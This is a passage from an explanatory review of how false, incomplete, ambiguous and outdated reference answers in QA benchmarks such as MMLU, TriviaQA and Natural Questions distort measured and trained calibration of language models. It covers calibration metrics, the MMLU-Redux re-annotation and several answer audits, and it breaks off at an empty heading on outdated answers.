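# Errors in the reference answers of question-answering benchmarks and their effect on measured and trained calibration

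## How reference answers become calibration data

Language models state false things as fluently as true ones. A partial remedy is to have the model give a probability, called its confidence, with each answer. Confidence helps a reader only if it matches how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on.

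Checking calibration takes hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. Researchers get these from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions stored with one accepted answer, or a short list of them, called the reference answer. A model's answer is marked right only if it agrees with the reference answer. But some reference answers are false, incomplete or out of date, and some questions have no single answer. As a result, some right answers are marked wrong, and occasionally wrong answers are marked right, and these mistakes carry over into the calibration figure.

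### From one question to a calibration figure

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI. One of its questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. To measure confidence, the researchers ask the model for its best guess and a percentage, so it might reply "Michio Sugeno, 90%".

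A grader compares the reply with the reference answer and gives the reply a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For SimpleQA, the grader is a version of ChatGPT with written instructions, which sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Other graders are simple rules, such as checking whether the two strings match exactly or counting the words they share. For multiple-choice questions, the grader only compares two letters.

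From here on, the calculation uses only the confidence, 0.9, and the label, 1, without the question or the answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the label as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It defines the model as calibrated if the labels of all answers with confidence v average v. Both definitions use equivalence to the reference answer in place of truth.

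The next step is to sort the answers by confidence into a reliability table. Here is one for ten invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Marked right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 points |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each row weighted by its number of answers: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.07. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its label, with no grouping. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The sum over the ten answers is 1.89, so the Brier score is 0.189.

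AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer marked right has higher confidence than one marked wrong, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 14 of them and ties in 8, so AUROC is (14 + 4)/24, or 0.75. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

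The Brier score, where lower is better, is attractive for training because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer gets the label 1 with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. With p at 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the probability here is that of the correctness label. A proper scoring rule therefore favours a model that predicts how its answers will be labelled, which is the same as knowing when it is right only if the labels are accurate.

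Suppose the one answer marked wrong in the 90% row of the table above was in fact right, and the reference answer was false. The true accuracy of that row is then 100%, the true Brier score is 0.109 and the true AUROC is 0.90. The ECE stays at 0.07, but the model is underconfident by ten points in that row, although the table shows it as overconfident by ten.

### The benchmarks and their double use

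Five benchmarks matter most here, and their reference answers have quite different origins.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for graduate and medical licensing exams, so the answer keys presumably came from those sources too.

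Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built TriviaQA by gathering about 96,000 questions with short free-text answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Trivia enthusiasts had written both the questions and the answers. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs real queries to Google's search engine with Wikipedia pages. Annotators marked a long and a short answer on the page where these existed. Each training question was labeled by one annotator, and each development or test question by five.

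The HotpotQA dataset (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. According to *QAScore* (2022), crowd workers wrote the questions and answers. Each answer is either a span of text from the articles or a yes or no.

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each chosen so that at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. One human annotator wrote each question and answer with a supporting link, a second answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) still reports "noisy and incorrect labels" in the dataset.

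In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used MMLU and TriviaQA to study confidence, though neither benchmark was built for that purpose. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probability a model gave each lettered option with how often options given that probability matched the answer key, and found that their largest models were well calibrated. On free-text questions, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence.

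Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For every TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and compared each with the reference answer by string matching. If 20 matched, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". On TriviaQA questions outside the training data, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. Under this scheme, one false reference answer can produce 30 wrong labels for the same question. The researchers acknowledged a limit of this kind in general terms, writing that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say.

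Using reference answers both to train and to measure calibration has since become routine. Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with a reward that includes the Brier score, and tested it on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also takes its training labels from HotpotQA. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses TriviaQA for questions with a single answer. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) does too, with about 5,000 questions each for training and testing.

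| Study | Training labels from | Confidence measured on | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | TriviaQA | MMLU, TriviaQA, others | string comparison (TriviaQA) |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA, others | exact string match (HotpotQA) |
| Li and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, TriviaQA, others | GPT-4o (HotpotQA) |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, others | word overlap |
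| Wang and colleagues | TriviaQA, others | TriviaQA, others | GPT 5.4 |

Studies that only measure confidence use the same benchmarks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) sampled questions from MMLU and TriviaQA to compare models' confidence with people's trust in them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) still used TriviaQA to test Claude Sonnet 4.6. TriviaQA thus remains a standard test of whether models can tell what they know, although it dates from 2017 and models have largely mastered it.

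Reference answers can also affect training less visibly, when they are used to filter the training data. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured five open models on TriviaQA and then fine-tuned one of them on data from TriviaQA and other tasks. For the free-text tasks, they had the model write its own solutions and kept only those judged correct against the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, this filter discards the correct solutions before training starts.

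The size of the effects that these studies report is a reason to care about small label errors. Damani and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, against 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues brought Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from 0.19 to 0.04 on TriviaQA. No plausible rate of faulty references would erase improvements that large. But once the remaining gap is three or four points, a few percent of wrong labels are as big as the gap itself, and a comparison between two well-trained models may turn on them. (The studies also group answers differently. Kadavath and colleagues and Xie and colleagues form ten groups of equal size, while Wang and colleagues use a smoothed version without groups, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little anyway.)

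Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also train on HotpotQA in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Their theory explicitly assumes that every question has a "deterministic and well-defined set of correct answers", an assumption that most of this work makes without stating it.

### Faulty items and grader errors

A faulty item is a question that breaks this assumption, or one whose stored answer does not do justice to it. There are four ways for this to happen:

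- The reference answer is wrong. "What is the capital of Australia?" has the reference answer "Sydney".
- The reference answer is incomplete. "Who won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics?" has only "Marie Curie", although Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel shared the prize.
- The question is ambiguous. "What is the largest US state?" has "Alaska", which is true by area, while California is the largest by population.
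- The reference answer is outdated. "Who is the British monarch?" has "Elizabeth II".

Real items do not always fit under one heading. Wei and colleagues found that some SimpleQA questions, such as the date of Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, have reputable sources that contradict each other. It is hard to say whether the stored date is wrong or the question has no settled answer. Some researchers screen for such cases beforehand. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) excludes answers that are date ranges or of the form "either X or Y" and, for one type of error, questions that require knowledge newer than the models' training data. That should catch many incomplete and outdated references, but it does not catch answers that are simply wrong, such as "Sydney".

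Grader error is a separate problem in which the reference answer is correct but the comparison with the model's answer is wrong. An exact string match marks "Everest" wrong when the reference answer is "Mount Everest". A lenient word-overlap rule can accept "George H. W. Bush" when the reference answer is "George W. Bush", because the two names share almost all their words.

TriviaQA lists aliases beside each main reference answer, which is meant to prevent the first problem. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the main form matched a model's own correct answer in only 77% of cases. A grader that applied the same matching test to the main form alone would mark nearly a quarter of the right answers wrong.

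Someone has to inspect a disagreement between an answer and a reference to find out which of the two problems caused it. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 answers wrong. They found that 15 of these were grader errors, 13 were the annotator's mistakes, and 28 pointed to real faults in the data, so they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Wang and colleagues audited 100 TriviaQA items by hand and found three wrong reference answers and five incomplete ones. Excluding the items with incomplete reference answers, the auditor agreed with the GPT 5.4 grader every time.

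Replacing string matching with a strong language model removes most grader errors like the one in the "Everest" example. It cannot fix a wrong reference, because a grader that follows its instructions exactly will still mark "Canberra" wrong.

### Which way the labels err

Two rates describe the combined damage from both sources. Alpha is the share of truly right answers that the grader marks wrong, and beta is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are truly right. If the grader marks 40 of those 800 wrong, alpha is 5%. If it marks 2 of the other 200 right, beta is 1%. Measured accuracy is then 76.2%, while true accuracy is 80%. Both rates depend on the benchmark, the grader, and what the model tends to answer.

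Faulty items raise alpha much more than beta. If the reference gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, every model that answers "Canberra" is marked wrong. A model that does not know the capital is marked right only if it happens to answer "Sydney", while "Melbourne" and "Perth" are still correctly marked wrong. An incomplete reference cannot raise beta, because every answer it lists is true. In the TriviaQA audit by Wang and colleagues, half of the sample consisted of 25 answers marked right and 25 marked wrong. All three wrong references were in that half, and all three were among the answers marked wrong. This is the expected direction, although three items are very few.

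Beta is not always negligible, though. "Sydney" is the most natural mistake, and a model may well share it with whoever wrote the reference answer, especially if both relied on the same websites. An outdated reference agrees with a model whose training data are equally old. Multiple choice also limits the number of possible wrong answers. With four options and a wrong key, a model that picks at random among the three false options matches the key one time in three.

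As models improve, the balance shifts further toward right answers being marked wrong, because there are more right answers to mismark. If a model is right on 950 of 1,000 questions and alpha is 3%, about 28 right answers are marked wrong. Added to the model's 50 real mistakes, they make up more than a third of the errors the benchmark counts.

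## Expert re-annotation of MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough count of faulty questions in MMLU. Fourteen annotators, all co-authors of the paper, checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, keeps the original questions, options and answer keys and adds a verdict on each question. From these verdicts, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's 14,042 test questions contain an error.

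### The protocol and the fault categories

The annotators made the same checks in the same order for every item. They first checked whether the question was clear and complete, then whether the options were. If both were, they checked whether exactly one option was correct and, last, whether the answer key marked that option.

To verify a reference answer, the annotators searched the web for the original question with the same options. If they found it in a credible source, they checked the answer given there but decided for themselves whether to trust it. Otherwise, they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they were still unsure, they marked the question as needing an expert.

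Each faulty item gets one category:

| Category | Estimated share of MMLU | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | an econometrics question cites an "equation 16" that it does not contain | remove or rewrite |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | one option from the source appears as two | remove or rewrite |
| No correct option | 0.62% | the correct option disappeared when someone cut five options to four | remove or rewrite |
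| Several correct options | 1.54% | two options are synonyms | accept each correct option |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | the source gives B and MMLU stores C | change the key |

Because the checks run in this order, an item with both an unclear question and a wrong key counts only as unclear, so the share of wrong keys is, if anything, too low.

Changing the key's letter fixes only the items whose key is wrong. An item with several correct options needs a grader that accepts any of them, and if confidence is the probability of a letter, the probabilities of all the correct letters have to be added. Items in the first three categories, which make up more than half of the total, have no correct letter. MMLU-Redux stores the annotators' suggested answers in a separate column and leaves MMLU's keys in place, so anyone who scores a model on the full dataset without filtering it is still using the faulty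 keys.

Annotators agreed more in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators in five of the worst subjects with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for whether an item was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

### An uneven spread

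The annotators found 338 faulty items among the 5,700, which is 5.9%. The published estimate is higher because it weights each subject by its size. Professional law, for example, has 1,534 test questions, and 18 of the 100 sampled ones were faulty, which suggests about 276 faulty questions in the whole subject. The same calculation for all 57 subjects gives about 912, or 6.49% of 14,042. (The paper's text also mentions "more than 9%", which does not fit its own counts.)

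Professional law accounts for about 30% of the estimated faults. Because only 100 of its questions were sampled, its fault rate is uncertain by seven or eight percentage points either way, which alone shifts the estimate for all of MMLU by about 0.8 points. A range of 5.5% to 7.5% would be a fairer summary than a figure with two decimal places.

| Subject | Test questions | Faulty per 100 | Most common fault |
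|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | wrong key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | wrong key (21) |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | several correct options (11) |
| Human sexuality | 131 | 17 | unclear question (11) |
| Business ethics | 100 | 14 | unclear question (14) |
| Formal logic | 126 | 13 | several correct options (9) |

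Nine subjects, including philosophy, prehistory and college physics, had no faulty items in the sample, and ten more had only one each.

The causes of the errors vary by subject, as do the error rates. In virology, many of the wrong reference answers are to easy questions, such as picking the description of a pandemic, so the annotators suspect that something went wrong when the MMLU team extracted the items from a textbook's website. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines in the source, so part of the question became option A and the original option D was lost. The law questions assume US law without specifying it. In global facts, sources conflict on some answers, such as how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013.

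Different kinds of fault are concentrated in different subjects. Virology has 1.2% of MMLU's questions but more than a quarter of the estimated wrong answer keys. Professional law has nearly four fifths of the questions with more than one correct option.

### Scores on the sound questions

Gema and colleagues took the answers of ten leading models of the time from HELM, a public leaderboard, and compared their accuracy on all questions with their accuracy on the sound ones. These are the ranges across the ten models in four subjects:

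| Subject | Sound questions | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 55–60% | 86–93% |
| College chemistry | 75 | 53–65% | 64–76% |
| Logical fallacies | 74 | 84–93% | 92–100% |
| Professional law | 82 | 64–75% | 61–77% |

Most of the models' apparent mistakes in virology came from errors in the MMLU items rather than from poor knowledge of the subject. In professional law, by contrast, removing nearly a fifth of the questions hardly changes the range of model scores.

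The paper also stresses changes in model ranking, but the evidence for these is weaker. Its main example is Llama 3.1 405B, which rises from 16th to first in virology. However, the earlier rank appears to count every model on the leaderboard, and the later one only the ten. Llama was eighth among those ten before the correction. Only three questions separate first place from tenth on the 43 sound virology questions. In college chemistry, Qwen2 72B drops from first of the ten to eighth, six questions behind the leaders. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

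In a second example, GPT-4's reported accuracy on human sexuality falls from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. These figures are inconsistent, because 83 in 100 questions are sound, so missing 57% of those would mean missing at least 47% of all questions, not 9%. Some difference in scoring or answer format must explain the discrepancy.

Models usually match the key less often on faulty items than on sound ones, but in professional law and formal logic they match it about as often or more. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models memorised the benchmark. The pattern could also arise without memorisation, because most of the faulty items in both subjects have several correct options and the key is usually one of them, so a knowledgeable model will often pick it. This would also explain why the law scores barely move.

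### Searching for faults with option probabilities

Reviewers have read 5,700 questions, but the work is slow and the other 8,342 are still unchecked. Gema and colleagues tried to automate the search for errors with four models from 2024. Claude 3 Opus, given retrieved web passages, found 84% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 28 out of 100.

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (August 2026), Song and Park use a cheaper way to find faulty items. They replace an item's wrong options with names of cities, such as Paris and Seoul, and measure the probabilities that three small open models give to the letters A to D. Because the cities are implausible answers, the keyed answer should be obvious, and average accuracy on their MMLU sample rises from 60.2% to 98.6%. If the models still give a city a higher probability than the keyed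 answer, the item goes to a human reviewer.

One MMLU question that failed this test asks for a biotic factor, meaning a living one, that could affect the growth of a population. The key is "Destruction of the ozone layer", but the ozone layer is not alive, and the correct option is a sudden reduction in the animals' food. When the other options were replaced with cities, the models chose a city over the ozone layer. Another question that failed asks for the probability of rolling a three with a die, and its key reads "6-Jan" because a spreadsheet converted 1/6 to a date.

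Across samples of 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, 30 items failed the test. On review, 21 of them were false alarms. Fifteen were negative questions such as "Which of these is not part of an atom?", for which "Paris" is as good an answer as the intended "isotope". In the other six, a city happened to fit, as when a question asked where to go to eat blowfish and Tokyo was among the options. Of the remaining nine possible faults, three were wrong answer keys.

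Song and Park tested how many faulty items the method misses, using 373 of their MMLU items that also appear in MMLU-Redux. The experts had marked nine of these as faulty. The city test flagged two items, both faulty. Adding a language model that looks for badly formed questions and options raised the number of flagged items to 11, of which four were faulty. Nine faulty items are too few to estimate precise rates. They are also fewer than expected, since the fault rate in MMLU-Redux as a whole is more than twice as high.

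The low yield is also due to the test's design. Replacing the other options removes any second correct answer, so the test cannot detect items with several correct options, the main problem in law. It also misses wrong keys that are plausible. If the key to a question about Australia's capital is "Sydney", a model will still choose it over a replacement option such as "Paris". The test does catch absurd keys and mangled text, but a flag is only a reason to read the item.

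### Do translations inherit the faults?

Researchers have translated MMLU into dozens of languages. Translation changes an item's wording but normally not its answer key, so wrong keys should carry over. A benchmark of Arabic dialects allows a partial check of this.

Native or near-native speakers translated 3,135 questions from 32 subjects of MMLU-Redux into five Arabic dialects for *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes MMLU-Redux as high-quality, but its annotators had marked 191 of the 3,200 questions in those subjects as faulty, 57 of them in virology. The translated set has only 65 fewer questions, so it must include at least 126 of the marked ones. The annotators attributed the fault to the answer key in only 63 of the 191 cases, so corrected keys could have repaired at most 63 questions. At least 63 questions with other faults therefore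 remained, unless the translators rewrote them.

A later audit of the same set is consistent with these findings. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic language models developed at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence with partners, describes how the team cleaned its test sets. They took every item that at least one of several strong models had answered incorrectly and gave it to three frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They removed an item only if all three found a significant issue, and Arabic speakers reviewed a sample of the removals. The team removed 935 of the 15,675 items in the dialect set, or 6.0%. The rate across all 15 audited sets was 5.3%.

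The 935 removals amount to 187 per dialect, close to the 191 marked questions, but the two lists may differ. The judges could also catch errors that the translators had introduced, and they never saw an item on which every selected model agreed with the key, so a wrong key that all of those models had memorised would survive. The selection probably favours wrong keys that the models have not memorised, since a strong model will almost certainly disagree with them. The judges attributed 48% of the issues to the stored answer, compared with a third in MMLU-Redux for the same subjects.

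After the cleaning, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.6 points on the dialect set, while one of the smallest models gained one point. Strong models give more right answers that faulty reference answers can mark wrong, but choosing items that these models miss also increases their gains. *Jais 3* reports that model rankings stayed essentially the same. Because nearly 15,000 items remained, this is better evidence about model order than the 43 virology questions.

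Translations also add errors of their own. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) separates these from errors already in the English, using machine translations of MMLU and four other benchmarks into European languages. Some English errors disappeared in translation. Others survived, such as "terrestrial plants" in a science question that meant planets, which was carried over into German. In French, translation introduced a new error when "Wrong" in a question about morals became "Faux", meaning false. Translation errors were associated with accuracy 6 to 8 points lower, after controlling for errors in the English and for whether the model had solved the English version. They too changed scores more than rankings.

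*Recovered in Translation* (2026) traces many such errors in Global-MMLU and Okapi, two widely used translations of MMLU, to translating the question and its options separately. In languages with grammatical gender, this can leave only the correct option agreeing grammatically with the question, so a model can get credit for an answer it did not know.

### Calibration subject by subject

Errors in the worst subjects barely affect a calibration figure for the whole of MMLU, but they can dominate the figures for those subjects. Suppose a model states 91% confidence on every virology question and is right on 91% of the sound ones, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the sound questions. Several of the ten models had about this accuracy on sound questions, and their measured accuracy on all virology questions was at most 60%. Scored against the original keys, the model would seem overconfident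 by about 31 points. Virology has a weight of only 1.2% in the pooled figure, so the same gap adds less than 0.4 points there.

A chart of calibration by subject could thus suggest that models are dangerously overconfident about viruses and quite trustworthy about philosophy, when much of the difference lies in the answer keys. (A real model may be less confident on a garbled question, which would narrow the gap somewhat.)

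The fault rate alone does not predict how much the errors distort measured accuracy. College chemistry has 25 faulty items per 100 and professional law has 18, but correcting them raises GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 23 points in chemistry and lowers it by four in law. A wrong answer key causes correct answers to be scored as mistakes. When a question has several correct options, a model that can identify them all may split its probability between two of them, and its lower confidence in each then looks like uncertainty about the answer.

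Excluding the faulty items removes most of this bias but leaves only 43 questions. With that many questions and 91% measured accuracy, a model's true accuracy can be estimated only to within about nine percentage points, so moderate miscalibration in virology would be hard to detect. Leaving the items in does more harm if the figures are used for recalibration, because a correction fitted to virology's original keys would teach the model in this example to state about 60% confidence where it is right 91% of the time.

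## Audits of TriviaQA and Natural Questions

Unlike MMLU items, which each have one stored letter to check, questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions take free-text answers, and the stored references may omit a correct one. Auditors of these two benchmarks therefore have to look for false, incomplete and outdated references, and for questions with several fair readings. They have sampled questions in very different ways, and their published rates of these problems range from 2% to 37%.

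### How each set got its references

Quiz writers want questions with one definite answer, so most TriviaQA questions lead to a single name. The aliases stored with each answer are other names that Wikipedia lists for the same person or thing, so they do not help when a question has two different answers or when the correct answer changes. For example, the answer to a question about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam tennis final becomes outdated when another British man reaches one. TriviaQA also copied any typos and mistakes from the websites where it got its questions.

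Each query in Natural Questions came with the Wikipedia page on which annotators had marked the answer, but most tests of language models use a later version, often called NQ-open. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that researchers made NQ-open by keeping only the questions with answers of up to five tokens (roughly words) and discarding the pages. A question that was clear beside its page can be ambiguous without it, such as "When does the next episode of iZombie air?", which has a different answer every week.

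Taking reference answers from text marked on a page also produces errors that a quiz writer would be unlikely to make. For example, the reference answer to "what season does bart bass die in gossip girl?" is an opening bracket.

TriviaQA also accepts more answers per question, on average, than Natural Questions. In *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) counted an average of 14.02 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA, including aliases, and 1.79 in Natural Questions, which has no aliases.

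| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | quiz enthusiasts | people searching Google |
| Source of the references | quiz answers plus Wikipedia aliases | text marked on a Wikipedia page |
| Accepted answers per question | 14.02 | 1.79 |
| Faults to expect | copied mistakes and typos, outdated facts | ambiguity, missing answers, badly cut text, outdated facts |

### Early audits

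The 2020 EfficientQA competition asked teams to build question-answering systems within set memory limits. The organisers tested the systems on new questions, collected in the same way as Natural Questions, with up to five reference answers each. They counted an answer as right if its text exactly matched a reference answer. Because they expected this rule to reject good answers, they also had three raters judge each answer as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. "Possibly correct" covered answers that hold under some reading of the question, or that were true at some time since the web began.

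One of the leading systems scored 53.9% by string match. Its accuracy was 67.4% when the raters' definitely correct answers counted, and 79.9% when possibly correct answers counted too. To find out why, the organisers analysed 50 questions for which the raters had judged an unmatched answer definitely correct, and 50 for which they had judged one possibly correct:

| Reason for the mismatch | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
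|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 60% | 22% |
| Ambiguous person, thing or event | 20% | 20% |
| Different level of detail | 14% | 6% |
| Open-ended question | 6% | 4% |
| Unclear what kind of answer is wanted | – | 20% |
| Answer depends on the date | – | 18% |
| Incorrect reference answer | 2% | 6% |

(The table leaves out four rarer reasons, and a question can have more than one.)

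The 2% and 6% in the last row are shares of the questions on which a system disagreed with the reference and the raters sided with the system, not fault rates for Natural Questions as a whole. They represent only one and three questions, respectively. If the true share were 5%, a sample of 50 would contain one case or none more than a quarter of the time.

Ambiguity was much more common than false references. Min and colleagues classed only 51.5% of the questions as unambiguous, meaning that at least three of the five original annotators had given a short answer and none of the three raters had found the question ambiguous. However, the raters often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous (kappa 0.23). All three found "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could refer to a player, a team or anyone including coaches. Two of them still rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct,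 although two coaches have more rings. Each rater gave a different verdict on "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if the question is about a team.

Restricting the test to unambiguous questions barely changed the ranking of the systems, with only two nearly tied ones swapping places. But it did change accuracy, which measured calibration depends on. The share of the leading system's answers judged definitely correct rose from 67% on all questions to 83% on the unambiguous ones. If that system had stated 80% confidence on every question, it would look overconfident by 13 points on the full set and underconfident by 3 points on the unambiguous questions.

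Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with newer systems in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in NQ-open's test set and collected the answers of 12 systems, two of which were OpenAI's InstructGPT with different prompts. Two of the researchers judged the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which were also reference answers. A third settled the 202 disagreements, most of which concerned ambiguous, list-style or time-dependent questions.

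Given 64 example questions first, InstructGPT had an accuracy of 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgment, so exact match marked at least 55% of its correct answers wrong.

Across all systems, the human judges accepted 493 answers that the string match had rejected. About half of these differed from the reference only in wording. Another 20.6% answered questions that have several possible answers, and 15% were more or less detailed than the reference. Ambiguous questions and wrong references together accounted for 14%, or about 69 answers. One wrong reference gives the largest ethnic group in Mexico as the K'iche', a Maya people who live mainly in Guatemala, when the right answer is mestizos.

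The 14% is a share of answers, and one bad question can contribute several answers, so it does not give the share of bad questions.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tried language models as graders. GPT-4 accepted all but 137 of the 493 right answers, mainly because it recognised different wordings. On ambiguous questions and questions with wrong reference answers, the automated graders did little better than the string match.

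In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), annotators screened 3,610 items from Natural Questions and 2,000 from TriviaQA, and removed an item if at least two of them found it improper. They removed 590 (16.3%) from Natural Questions and 62 (3.1%) from TriviaQA.

The shares of questions removed are not error rates either. The annotators removed questions whose answers can change, whether or not they had changed, and references that were garbled or obviously did not answer the question. They deliberately kept references that were merely false, such as "film" as the answer to whether Star Wars was first a book or a movie, although the novelisation came out months before the film. Comparing the two benchmarks is more informative, because the annotators applied the same rules to both. They removed five times as large a share of Natural Questions as of TriviaQA.

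The same study provides a rare measurement of grader error on its own. Its annotators judged each model's answer against the question and the stored reference, false or not, so a disagreement between an annotator and an automatic grader is mostly the grader's mistake. On Natural Questions, pooled over five systems, the verdicts give these rates:

| Grader | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
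|---|---|---|
| String match | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 12% |

GPT-3.5 rejected as many right answers as the string match did and accepted three times as many wrong ones. On a question about the first chief minister of West Bengal, for instance, it accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy, although the reference was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Long answers from Bing Chat caused many of its errors. Without them, it marked 14% of right answers wrong. The newer GPT 5.4 grader in the TriviaQA audit described earlier did far better, but calibration studies from 2023 may well contain labels as unreliable as GPT-3.5's.

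Yu and colleagues gave the same 3-billion-parameter model either Wikipedia passages or Google search results. The search results raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.3% to 70.1% but lowered it on Natural Questions from 50.1% to 45.0%. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the many time-dependent questions in Natural Questions, where newer information leads a model to answers that differ from the outdated references. A manual review of 100 Natural Questions items reportedly found 13 temporal faults and 16 incomplete answers. If the reviewers picked those items from a model's mistakes, the share of such faults in the whole benchmark would be much lower.

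### TriviaQA in 2026

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues audited 100 TriviaQA items in September 2026 and found three wrong references, all among the 25 answers marked wrong in one half of the sample. Their study follows open models through training, and the other half came from its "contrast set" of questions that one version of a model answers correctly and another gets wrong. All 50 references from this set were correct, although three were incomplete.

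The contrast set has a lower rate of false reference answers because it includes only questions where at least one version of the model matched the reference, which rarely happens when the reference is false. This selection favours questions with correct references, so 3 in 100 is not an estimate for TriviaQA as a whole.

The other half of the audit, where the rate was three in 25 (12%), allows a rough estimate. If a model's answers match the reference on 75% of questions, then 12% of the remaining quarter is 3% of all questions. But with only 25 items, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 31%, which puts the final figure between 0.6% and 8%. The audit also relied on one member of the research team, who looked for an online source for each reference.

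Estienne, Ernst and colleagues needed reliable labels to test the new way of scoring confidence they present in *ECUASn* (May 2026). Their first experiments had convinced them that automatic labels for TriviaQA were often wrong, so they cleaned a random subset by hand. They report starting with 450 questions and keeping 455, so one of the numbers must be a misprint and the number they dropped is unknown.

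Their reasons for dropping questions are more useful:

- **Garbled wording.** One question reads "Who first drew Mickey Mouse when ?Disney first supplied the voice?"
- **Changed answers.** One asks for the father-in-law of the footballer Sergio Agüero.
- **Nonsense in the references.** Some stored answers even contained offensive messages, which the researchers reported to Hugging Face, the site that hosts the dataset.

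The researchers accepted the labels for 256 of the 455 remaining questions without review because every system they tested matched a reference exactly. They read the answers to the other 199 themselves. A false reference could go undetected only if all the systems repeated the same false answer or the researchers overlooked the error. The second is more likely, because the paper describes the human review partly as judging whether an answer means the same as the reference.

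### Outdated answers

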